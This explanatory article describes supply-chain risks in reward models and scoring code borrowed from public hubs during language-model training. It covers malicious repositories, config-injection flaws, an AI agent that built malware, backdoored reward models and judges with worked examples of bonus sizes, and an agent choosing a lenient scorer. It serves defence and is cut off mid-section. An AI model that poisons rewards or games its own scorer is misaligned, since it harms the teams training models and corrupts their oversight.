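# Reward Models and Scoring Code Taken from Public Repositories During AI Training

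## What a reward component does, and why it is often downloaded

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, something assigns a number to what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with high numbers become more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and to imitate example conversations. They call the model being trained the policy, each attempt at a task a rollout, and the number a reward.

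The reward component computes the numerical reward used in training. It may be a neural network, a language model with grading instructions, or a few lines of ordinary code. A team that needs one can build it or download one that strangers have put on a public site. Downloading has become very easy. In TRL, an open-source training library from the company Hugging Face, it takes one line of text.

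### One step of training

A common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which arrived with the DeepSeekMath model. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for the algorithm in TRL, describes how a step runs. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several answers to each. The reward component scores every answer. The trainer then converts the scores into advantages, which express how well each answer did against the others to the same prompt:

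A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group of answers to the same prompt. Finally, the trainer updates the policy's weights to make the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the score.

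Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the policy produces four rollouts. A strict checker accepts a rollout only if it gives a single final answer of 102, while a lenient one accepts any rollout whose text contains "102".

| Rollout | Final answer | Strict score | Advantage | Lenient score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 112 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
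| 3 | 96 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 4 | "either 102 or 112" | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |

With the strict checker, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43 (dividing by four). The update pushes the policy towards the first rollout and away from the other three. The lenient checker changes only one score, but this changes all four advantages. The update now reinforces the hedged answer as strongly as the correct one. It reinforces the correct answer less than before and pushes the policy harder away from the two wrong answers, even though their scores are unchanged. Over thousands of prompts, the policy would drift towards listing several guesses, because a list is rewarded whenever any guess on it is right.

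Nothing else in the step could correct this, because the algorithm receives only the four scores, not the true product of 17 and 6. GRPO as first published also included a penalty on how far the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself (the KL divergence), which slows all drift, good or bad. But Hugging Face sets the penalty's weight to zero by default, citing several studies that found it unnecessary, and leaving it out has become common. Without it, the scores alone determine which way the policy moves.

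Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so 10, 0, 0, 0 produces the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0 or 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50. A downloaded reward model's slight, possibly meaningless preference for one answer can therefore cause as large an update as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. TRL lets users turn off the division, in which case the size of the update depends on the scorer's raw scale. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the scores provide no training signal for that prompt. TRL logs how often this happens, which gives an early sign that a scorer does not distinguish between the policy's answers.

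### Reward models, judges, scoring code and environments

Scoring code is the simplest kind of component. In TRL it can be any function that takes in the answers and returns a list of numbers, and the trainer treats all such functions alike. The examples in the manual are a few lines each. One rewards an answer for its length. Another returns 1 if the answer puts its reasoning and its result between the required tags, and 0 otherwise. A third extracts the text inside a box and compares it with a reference, so a boxed 6 scores 0 for the equation 3x − 5 = 10. For programming tasks, the scoring code usually runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the policy's code works correctly.

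Even short scoring code contains decisions that a borrower inherits. *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), a walkthrough for newcomers, examines a scorer before using it in training. The task is to sort names alphabetically over one to three turns of conversation. The scorer measures how similar the model's list is to the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises the result to the fourth power. The exponent is the original developer's judgement about how much near misses should count. With it, a list with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.66, and one with 0.5 scores 0.06.

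For qualities that no short program can check, such as whether a summary is clear or a reply helpful, developers turn to a reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, this is typically a pretrained language model with a small extra network on top that outputs one number. It learns from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt x with two answers and picks the better one, y_w (the winner), over the other, y_l (the loser). The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the rater prefers the winner:

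P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all the pairs, a loss that *HPS* (2025), a paper on preference training, writes out in full. For one pair it is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the network gives both answers the same score, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred answer two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores that answer two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training to reduce this loss gradually moves the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls this the canonical way to build a reward model.

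The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. GRPO suits this kind of reward model because it also compares answers only within a group, but a cut-off tuned for one reward model is of little use for another's scores.

A reward model's score depends on more than what people prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many raters yields one score whose meaning depends on which pairs the raters saw, how the labels were modelled and which loss the developers chose. When raters disagree, those choices determine how much each rater's view counts, much as a voting rule does. Someone who downloads a finished reward model adopts those choices along with the weights, usually without knowing who the raters were.

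A judge model needs no training of its own. It is a language model that receives the question, the policy's answer, often a reference answer, and an instruction to grade. Judges are common in web research, where a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Their behaviour depends on the instruction's wording and the underlying model, so a team that borrows a judge must keep both fixed.

An environment packages scoring with the tasks and the program that runs them. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco start-up that runs a public registry of environments, defines one as "dataset + harness + scoring rules". The harness is the program that presents each task, gives the policy its tools and passes messages back and forth. An environment may score with unit tests, an answer checker, a judge, or a mixture. TRL also supports mixtures directly. An engineer can give it a list that combines a reward model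 from a public hub with the team's own functions, and the trainer adds up the results, applying any weights the engineer sets.

### Why teams borrow

Preference data is expensive because somebody has to read two answers for every comparison. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reports that the project could afford neither human labellers nor a commercial model such as ChatGPT as its source of preferences. The researchers instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 700,000 comparisons from seven open datasets. They tested it on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. A group with less computing power can skip that training and download a finished model from near the top of a leaderboard like RewardBench's, and the high ranking also makes the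 choice look informed.

Building environments takes a different sort of labour. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) offered bounties of $100 to $500 for simple environments and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for complex ones. These sums are modest for one environment but add up for a team that wants hundreds. Large laboratories spend millions on environments they keep private, according to company statements reported in The Decoder's *prime intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*. When it launched its registry, Prime Intellect argued in *Environments Hub* (2025) that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed closed and expensive. The company sells computing power to people who train on the registry, so it has a commercial reason to make that case. The bounties are better evidence of cost because they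 are prices the company offered to pay.

Public task collections also need cleaning, because each has its own conventions and grading scripts, and many of the tasks do not work. For Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, engineers brought 23 collections under one interface and, for several of them, ran every task with the known correct solution and again with no solution. They kept only the tasks that passed the first time and failed the second, which left 2,232 of the 4,703 programming tasks in a ByteDance collection. Few small teams would repeat that work when somebody has already posted the result. Sharing also makes results comparable, because everybody who trains on the same package measures progress with the same scorer.

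### Model hubs and environment registries

A model hub is a website that stores trained models and datasets for others to download, each under a name made up of its owner and a title. Hugging Face runs the best-known one. NVIDIA's chief executive put its size at more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, shared by over 18 million users (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Only some of those models are reward models.

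Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and Huang promised to keep the platform open to every model builder and not to require Nvidia's chips. The purchase had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the target, subject to clearance by regulators. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". For someone choosing a reward model, it matters more that Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, so the hub's owner would also be a major supplier of its contents.

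Environment registries are newer and work more like the package indexes programmers use to install software libraries. Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub on 27 August 2025. The company describes the hub as a proper Python registry, in which each environment is a module that lists the packages it needs and can be installed with a command. Two months after the launch, the company counted more than 400 environments and described just over 80 of them as reviewed. Its home page, *Own Your Intelligence*, now advertises more than 2,500 from the community. Meta and Hugging Face announced a second registry, the OpenEnv Hub, in October 2025 (Hugging Face, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*, 2025).

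Counting packages understates how much scoring relies on these sites, because one package can hold many tasks. The 23 collections in the July 2026 release contain about 365,000 tasks: roughly 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in web search and 28,600 in computer terminal use. The largest collection has 83,519. An error in the grading code that those tasks share would affect all of them.

### Who chooses the component

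Teams differ in how much of the choice they leave to software. In the more careful cases, an engineer picks a component by name and version, as in the sorting walkthrough. Its author browsed the registry, read the scoring code, installed version 0.1.5 of the environment and tested a small model, which scored 0.403 on average before training. After about eight hours of training on two rented GPUs, the average was 0.578. The author noticed that fifteen rollouts were too few to trust the difference, and a larger rerun confirmed the improvement. The scorer that supplied the training rewards also produced both averages, so they show improvement by that scorer's standard. This matters little here because the author had read the code and the task has a clear right answer.

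More often, the configuration names a component without fixing a version, because this is more convenient. The software then fetches the newest version when it installs the package on a fresh machine. For example, the installation command that Prime Intellect gives for one of its programming collections points to a code repository and a folder but specifies no version, and the company says it regularly updates its datasets and integrations. A model name on Hugging Face with no version specified likewise resolves to the current state of the owner's repository. Two runs a month apart can therefore use different scoring rules even if the team has changed nothing, so an engineer who read the code before the first run may not have read the code used in the second.

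In the most automated case, a person asks an AI agent to improve a model, and the agent searches the hub, compares the descriptions and adds the component it picks to the training run. The person may review that choice afterwards, or look only at the final score.

A borrowed component can fail in any of these ways:

- Loading it can run code that the uploader hid in the files.
- The weights of a reward model can contain a backdoor, so that it scores normally until a certain phrase or pattern appears and then rewards what an attacker wants.
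- An honest, well-made reward model can rank answers badly when the prompts or the policy differ from those its makers had in mind.
- Scoring code can contain mistakes, or terms that reward something its description leaves out.
- An agent that benefits from high scores can choose a lenient scorer.

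## From a name in a configuration file to running code

The first failure on that list can happen before the policy has answered any prompts. Suppose an engineer wants to train with InternLM2-7B-Reward, a reward model on Hugging Face, and types `internlm/internlm2-7b-reward` into the configuration file. Before the model can score anything, the software has to work out which account and version that name refers to, download the files, rebuild the neural network from them and, for this model, run Python code that came with the weights. In 2025 and 2026, attackers or security researchers found ways to interfere with almost every step.

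### What the trainer does with the name

In TRL, the name goes into a setting called `reward_funcs`. The trainer passes it to `from_pretrained`, the standard loading function in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the trainer uses the same loading options for the policy and the reward model. If an engineer turns on `trust_remote_code`, which lets a repository's own Python code run, because the policy has an unusual architecture, the reward model loads with the same permission, whoever uploaded it. The shared options also can't fix the versions of both models, since a commit identifier from the policy's repository does not exist in the reward model's. An engineer who wants to fix both versions has to load the reward model separately and pass the loaded model to the trainer, which TRL allows.

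Scoring code is loaded differently. TRL's command-line script accepts an import path such as `my_lib.rewards.custom_reward`, which names a package, a file inside it and a function. Python finds the package on the machine and runs the file from top to bottom while importing it, before the trainer calls the function. The same happens with every other package the file imports. An attacker doesn't need to exploit a flaw to run malicious code this way, because scoring code is meant to be run. The team's safety depends on whether the package on the machine is the one it meant to install.

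A correct name does not guarantee safe code. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a common way to call many language models. The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed 500,000 credentials, including keys for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Meta froze its AI data work afterwards. Later that spring PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for organising training runs, carried a credential stealer for 42 minutes. A job that started on a fresh machine during that time and installed the newest version would have received the stealer without any change to the team's configuration.

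### Which account and which version

A Hugging Face model name consists of an account name and a repository name, separated by a slash. A revision selects a branch, a tag or an exact commit. Without a revision, the software uses the main branch.

The easiest way to interfere is to register a similar name. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, then among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader had imitated the name of OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The repository also contained a loader script that fetched software for stealing data from Windows machines. Downloading the files did no harm unless the victim also ran the script. But a hurried person checks the name, the description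 and the place on the trending list, and all three made the repository look legitimate.

*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, October 2026) described a wave of imitations of Qwen2, a family of open language models from Alibaba. The imitations mined cryptocurrency for the attacker on the machines of people who ran them, and one of the most popular contained no neural network. A team that tried to get scores from such a repository would soon notice a problem, but only after the code had run.

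Even a correctly spelled account name can come to refer to somebody else, because owners can rename their accounts. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarizes research by the security company JFrog, describes a malicious account that changed its name within a day of its first upload but kept the same internal number. Honest owners also rename and delete accounts. If a site then lets a stranger register the old name, the stranger can create a repository under the old title. Every tutorial and configuration file that still contains the name will then lead to the stranger's files, and someone who checked the owner a year ago would have no reason to check again.

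The files can also change while the owner stays the same. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) documents an attack that used this. An account called Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). Each file had a Windows remote-control program attached after the end of the weights, in a part that the software for running such models does not read. Each file also contained a chat template, a small script that formats a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Both templates were harmless at first, but on 26 November the account rewrote them so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to copy. That command unpacked and started the hidden program.

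An engineer who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that copies from before the 26th contain the program but lack the trigger. Pinning the download to an earlier commit would therefore have kept out the trigger but left the program on the disk.

Chat templates also matter for reward models. Düzgün notes that models in other formats carry the same kind of template in a separate file, and a reward model usually receives the prompt and the policy's answer formatted by such a template. Somebody who altered it could insert a sentence into every answer before the model scored it. This would shift the scores without changing the weights or letting any code escape onto the machine.

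### Rebuilding the network from the files

For years most models built with PyTorch, the main library for training neural networks, came as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call functions with inputs supplied in the file. Loading ordinary weights takes only a few harmless calls, but an attacker can add one that starts another program when the file is loaded. The first fake model in the JFrog case contained two such files.

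PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that accepts only the kinds of instruction weights need, and it has been the default since version 2.6. ThreatRoundup reports that this mode blocks both of the pickle files JFrog found. But the restriction has failed before. CVE-2025-32434, a PyTorch flaw disclosed in April 2025, let a specially made file run code even with the restricted mode on. The US vulnerability database scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Pluto Security compares its own discovery with this flaw in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*.

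The safetensors format needs no filter because it gives the loader no instructions to follow. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each array of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The loader also rejects a file if the arrays do not exactly fill the space after the header, so, as Düzgün explains, Mir2k's method of attaching a program after the weights would not work.

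This protection covers only the weights. The configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), the chat template and any Python code are separate files, and the loading software has different rules for each. JFrog's second fake model had no weights, so a scanner looking for dangerous pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The format also provides no check on what the numbers are for. Düzgün recalls a 2021 project, EvilModel, that stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. Such a file would be valid safetensors, although another program would have to extract and run the malware. Weights can also do harm by giving high scores to the wrong answers, which no file format could detect.

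Converting an old pickle checkpoint to a safer format still requires reading the untrusted files. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in a conversion function that came with Transformers. The function used outside text to execute Python without checking it properly, so anyone who converted a malicious checkpoint ran the attacker's code. The organisation made the flaw public on 18 December 2025, about two months after reporting it to a bug bounty programme. Because of this risk, conversion should run on a machine that holds no valuable data.

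### Python code that comes with the model

Transformers includes code for many common architectures. A developer who invents a different one can put Python files in the repository and add an entry to the configuration that points to them. Transformers will not run these files unless the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. They then run with all the permissions of the person or job that loads the model.

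The risk is more than marginal because some well-known reward models use the option. InternLM trained InternLM2-7B-Reward on more than 2.4 million preference pairs and reports a RewardBench score of 86.6, which makes it a natural choice for someone consulting a leaderboard. Although its weights are in safetensors, the sample code on its page sets the option twice, once for the model and once for the tokenizer, because the repository's own Python supplies the functions that return a score, compare two conversations and rank several. Most users copy sample code unchanged. Hugging Face was more cautious with its own machines. According to a notice on the same page, its hosted inference service did not support repositories containing custom code.

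The sample code for Qwen's maths reward models also sets the option. Whether a user needs it depends partly on the software that loads the model. SGLang is an open-source program for serving models to many users. Its *Reward models* documentation lists the reward models it supports and warns that some may require the permission. The example command starts Qwen's 72-billion-parameter maths reward model without it, presumably because SGLang has its own implementation of that architecture. The list also includes two Skywork reward models that use standard Llama and Gemma classes, for which Transformers already has the code. A team choosing between reward models of similar quality can avoid granting the permission altogether by using one of these.

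Without a fixed revision, the permission also covers every later change to the repository's Python code, whether by the owner or by anyone who takes over the account.

In the JFrog case, a new account published a supposed fine-tuned Llama model on 24 November 2026 whose configuration pointed to malicious Python files. The files collected environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, and the token that identifies a program to Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. They then uploaded this data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Training machines usually need to connect to Hugging Face, and a network filter that allows those connections would not have stopped the theft unless it also blocked uploads.

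JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, built to attack computer systems, had written, uploaded and tested the malware, although nobody has identified the person directing it. The agent's first test ran on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and published its API key and database password. Later that day the agent tried nine deliberately malformed repositories to learn how a tokenizer loads, then released the second fake model, with code aimed at servers that run models for many users. Hugging Face disabled everything the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The incident is better evidence of how quickly an agent can develop such an attack than of the damage it can do, since this agent went from a crude attempt to one that drew no warning in about five hours.

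### A configuration file that ran code

Pluto Security found a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that for about six months let a model's configuration file run a stranger's code even with `trust_remote_code` switched off. Many organisations forbid that option and regard loading a model without it as safe, which was wrong during that period.

A configuration file normally holds harmless facts such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The Transformers library copied every entry in the file into an internal settings object, including entries that only the library was supposed to set. One of these entries selects the implementation of attention, the calculation that relates the words of a text to each other. A recent feature allowed that entry to name a second repository on the hub, and the library would download a faster implementation from there and import it as Python. The developers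 had guarded the public version of the setting but missed the internal one. An attacker could publish a normal-looking model whose configuration pointed to code in another repository, and the ordinary loading call would run that code without a warning. TRL makes the same call when it receives a reward model's name.

The flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package. Version 4.56.0 came out on 29 August 2025, and the corrected version, 5.3.0, followed 187 days later, on 4 March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's narrower range is probably more accurate, because the company traced the vulnerable code path to a particular change in August 2025. The difference has no practical effect on users, since both sources recommend 5.3.0 or later.

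Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during the period. This is a very poor estimate of how many machines were at risk, because automated systems install the same library repeatedly and most of those installations lacked the optional package. That package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same months, less than 1% of the vulnerable library's total. Pluto replies that the package is common on the GPU servers that hold valuable data and cloud credentials. That is a fair point about who was exposed, but the number of exposed installations still seems to be far below 232 million, and each would also have had to load a malicious model to be compromised. The fake Privacy Filter, the real attack that Pluto cites to show the danger, did not use this flaw.

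Pluto proposed a severity of 9.6 out of 10, and the published score is 7.8. The published score is partly based on the assumption that a user must load the model. That assumption fits a person working manually better than a scheduled training job or an agent that tries out reward models on its own.

Hugging Face released a fix quickly, within ten days of Pluto's first report. The public advisory came 81 days later. Until then, the only notice to users was a line about a security vulnerability among the routine changes in the release notes. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for 7 to 8 million downloads a week, about 23% of the total. The corrected library ignores the internal setting when it comes from a configuration file, and requires `trust_remote_code` before loading an attention implementation from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto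 still objects to this method because the library blocks two named settings and accepts all others, so it is safe only if the developers thought of every dangerous one. A list of permitted settings would be safer, because the library would then block any setting the developers had overlooked.

Teams that loaded unfamiliar models during those months can search their saved configuration files for the setting, which both Pluto and OSV name.

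### What an intruder gains inside the training process

After it loads, the reward component stays in the training program for the rest of the run. Hostile code loaded with it, from the reward model's Python files or a package that the scoring code imports, has the same access to the machine as the trainer.

The obvious gain for an intruder is theft. Pluto lists cloud credentials, the keys used to log in to other servers, database passwords, training data and model weights, and adds that an intruder can use stolen credentials to move to other systems or install something that survives a restart. A training machine is a rewarding target because it often needs many of these things to fetch data, save large checkpoints to cloud storage and report progress to other services.

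An intruder could also change what the policy learns. Python lets code in one module replace functions in another, so a malicious tokenizer file could alter the scores from a legitimate reward model. A few alterations could be enough, because changing one score shifts the advantages of the whole group, as in the multiplication example. The same program also handles the prompts and answers. When a team generates answers with vLLM, a fast text-generation engine, TRL runs that engine inside the trainer's process by default. The intruder could therefore read the answers as they appear, or edit the policy's weights directly before the trainer saves them.

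Scoring code needs no such tricks, because TRL openly gives it a lot of information. A custom function receives the prompts, the model's answers, the trainer's current state and all the other columns of the dataset, which often include the correct answers. Hugging Face suggests using the trainer's state to adjust rewards as training progresses, for example to make a task gradually harder. A malicious function could use it to score correctly for the first few hundred steps, while an engineer is watching, and differently afterwards. The function can also add its own charts to the run's log, so it could show a false accuracy figure beside the trainer's real measurements.

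Hugging Face's manual also allows for functions that call a remote service for each score. Whoever runs that service can read all the answers the policy produces and can change the scoring rule mid-run without changing any file on the team's machine. An exact copy of the code would therefore not be enough to repeat the run.

The malware described above stole credentials, mined cryptocurrency or took control of Windows computers. None of it tampered with rewards. One would expect this from attackers after quick money, since they can sell a stolen key whatever the victim was working on, but need some idea of what the team is training and why to change a score usefully. The design of the software makes it possible for hostile code to tamper with rewards, but no case has been reported so far.

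### How common malicious repositories are

In the largest count available, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. Two were Mir2k's. The other three came from a second account, and their chat templates contained instructions for AI coding agents to download a script and run it. All five were GGUF models. Faisal gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, so the rate among those is about one in 45,000.

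Neither rate is an estimate for malicious models in general. The scan reported hostile templates and hidden programs in one format, and most teams load reward models in another. It was also a snapshot of a single day, 26 November, and could not include JFrog's 13 repositories or the fake Privacy Filter, which had come and gone two days earlier and in May, respectively. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that all five models Düzgün found were offline by 29 November. Removing a model from a hub does not delete copies on other sites or on users' disks, and the same article reports that an identical copy of one of the five was still available from Ollama, a separate service for running models locally, where it had 173 downloads.

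Other reports give much larger numbers because they count other things. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) counts 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories. Spaces are small web applications that Hugging Face hosts. The attackers used them to advertise fake cheats for video games, so a person training a language model would have no reason to open one.

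| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Düzgün | 5 repositories | GGUF models with hostile templates, two of them also with hidden programs, online on one day |
| ThreatRoundup, on JFrog | 13 repositories | One account's uploads: 2 fake models, 9 loading tests and 2 stores for stolen data |
| HiddenLayer | over 200,000 downloads | Downloads of one lookalike repository before its removal |
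| Pluto Security | 232 million downloads | Installations of a library with a flaw, whether or not anyone used it |
| The Hacker News | 3,501 Spaces | Web pages advertising fake game cheats |

The number of malicious repositories is also a poor guide to how many people encounter one. Düzgün's five had 2,428 downloads between them. The fake Privacy Filter alone had about 244,000 in under 18 hours by Pluto's count, a hundred times as many. That figure may overstate how many people were affected, since only 667 users had liked the repository and download counts include scripts as well as people. An attacker could generate many of the downloads to get the repository onto the trending list, and some of the remaining downloaders would never have run the loader.

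A team's risk therefore depends much more on how it chooses a model than on the overall rate. An engineer who copies a reward model's exact name from its makers' page, and loads a fixed version in safetensors with no custom code, avoids most of the attacks described here. Searching the hub for a promising title, or letting an agent do so, exposes the team to the lookalikes that attackers place there, and the trending list may also lead to them. None of the malicious repositories in these reports posed as a reward model. Reward models have far fewer users than chatbots, so a fake one would be of little use to an attacker who wants to steal as many passwords as possible, but it would suit one who wants to reach the few teams that train models.

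## Reward models with poisoned weights

A reward model can harm a training run even if its files contain no hidden code and its owner never changes them. An attacker can train the network to score ordinary text sensibly but give high scores to bad behaviour whenever a trigger is present, such as an odd word at the end of a prompt. A policy trained with this reward model may behave well unless the prompt contains the trigger.

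Experiments since 2023 have shown that attacks using poisoned reward models can work. Passing a backdoor on to somebody else's policy is much harder than planting it in the reward model, because an attacker who supplies only the reward model does not choose the prompts, the policy or the other rewards in the training run.

### How one network holds two sets of preferences

To plant a backdoor, an attacker takes some of the comparisons from which a reward model learns, adds the trigger to the prompt and swaps the labels, so that the training loss treats the worse answer as the better one. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, write the intended result as two inequalities:

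r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l)

r(x + trigger, y_w) < r(x + trigger, y_l)

As before, y_w is the answer an honest rater prefers. No prompt falls under both rules, so they do not conflict, and the network can learn the second with little damage to the first. A test without the trigger measures only the first rule.

A very small amount of poisoned data is enough to corrupt a reward model. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered 1% of the training pairs in four datasets. They put either "GOOD!" or "That is a good question!" in front of an answer and labelled that answer as the preferred one. A LLaMA reward model with 7 billion parameters then ranked the marked answer first in 83% to 91% of the test pairs where it should have ranked second. On unmarked pairs, average accuracy was 74.6% for the model poisoned with "GOOD!" and 75.2% for the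 one poisoned with the sentence, compared with 75.3% for a clean model. Such small differences would hardly affect a reward model's place on a leaderboard.

Shen and colleagues nevertheless doubted that the attack was practical, because it requires access to the reward model's training data, which most institutions guard. This is a good reason to think an outsider would struggle to corrupt a company's private reward model. But a stranger who trains and uploads their own reward model controls the training data and can poison as much of it as the attack needs.

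Judge models have the same weakness. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang et al., 2025) compared attackers with different amounts of access to a judge that grades answers from 1 to 5. An attacker who could only plant web pages, hoping a later training set would include them, raised a chosen chatbot's grades by about 20%. An attacker with full control of the judge's training, as somebody who uploads poisoned weights would have, raised them from 1.5 to 4.9. The chatbot's owner had trained it to put the trigger in all its answers, so the experiment shows that a downloaded judge can contain a strong backdoor, but it did not test whether a policy trained with that judge would acquire one.

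### What has to happen during training

The policy receives only the reward model's scores, never its weights. It can learn the attacker's behaviour only if the trigger occurs in the training rollouts, some answers to the triggered prompts already show the behaviour, and the planted bonus outweighs the rest of the score.

The size of the bonus is the easiest of these to work out. Suppose a prompt asks for help with a crime and ends with the trigger, and the policy refuses three times, with varying politeness, and complies once. The table shows the GRPO advantages under an unpoisoned reward model and two poisoned ones, one that adds 2 points to the compliant answer and one that adds 4.

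| Rollout | Honest score | Advantage | Score with bonus of 2 | Advantage | Score with bonus of 4 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2.0 | +0.99 | 2.0 | +1.51 | 2.0 | +0.17 |
| Refusal | 1.5 | +0.55 | 1.5 | +0.30 | 1.5 | −0.51 |
| Refusal | 1.0 | +0.11 | 1.0 | −0.90 | 1.0 | −1.18 |
| Complies | −1.0 | −1.65 | 1.0 | −0.90 | 3.0 | +1.52 |

The bonus of 2 fails because the update still makes the harmful answer less likely. The bonus has to exceed the gap between that answer's honest score and the average of the other three, which is 2.5 points here. Beyond that, a larger bonus adds little, because no answer in a group of four can have an advantage above 1.73. An attacker can therefore choose a moderate bonus that keeps the scores within a plausible range.

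A team makes the attack harder if it combines the reward model with its own scoring functions. If a separate safety check gave each refusal 3 points and the harmful answer none, the gap would grow to 5.5 points, and even the bonus of 4 would be too small. The attacker has to guess the gap in advance, without knowing what else the team will add or how it will weight the parts.

The policy must also produce the behaviour by chance before the algorithm can reinforce it. If the policy complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has a 0.8% chance of containing a harmful one. If the trigger also appears in only one prompt in twenty, about one group in 2,500 contains an answer the attacker wants to reward. The first few successes matter most because each makes the next more likely.

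The best evidence of what this growth looks like comes from an attack that did not tamper with the reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), Lai, Carlini and colleagues added training examples before reinforcement learning began, in which the model sent the user's question to an outside server controlled by the attacker and used the reply. The server usually returned correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than working alone. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B initially consulted the server in at most 0.2% of cases. No rollout did so in the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, but nearly all did by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, began to change at around step 40 and reached 98%. The behavior was less frequent on unfamiliar questions, at about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Claude.

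An engineer watching the first hundred steps of the Qwen run would have seen nothing unusual. The habit's growth depended on how many poisoned examples Qwen had been trained on beforehand. When Lai and colleagues repeated the run from a version trained with fewer, the habit never took hold in 600 steps.

An attacker who supplies only a reward model can reinforce only behavior that the policy already produces occasionally. For many models, this includes complying with harmful requests, writing careless code, and praising a particular company. The attacker cannot train the policy to write a secret password that it would never write by chance, however high the score for it.

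### How much poison the policy needs

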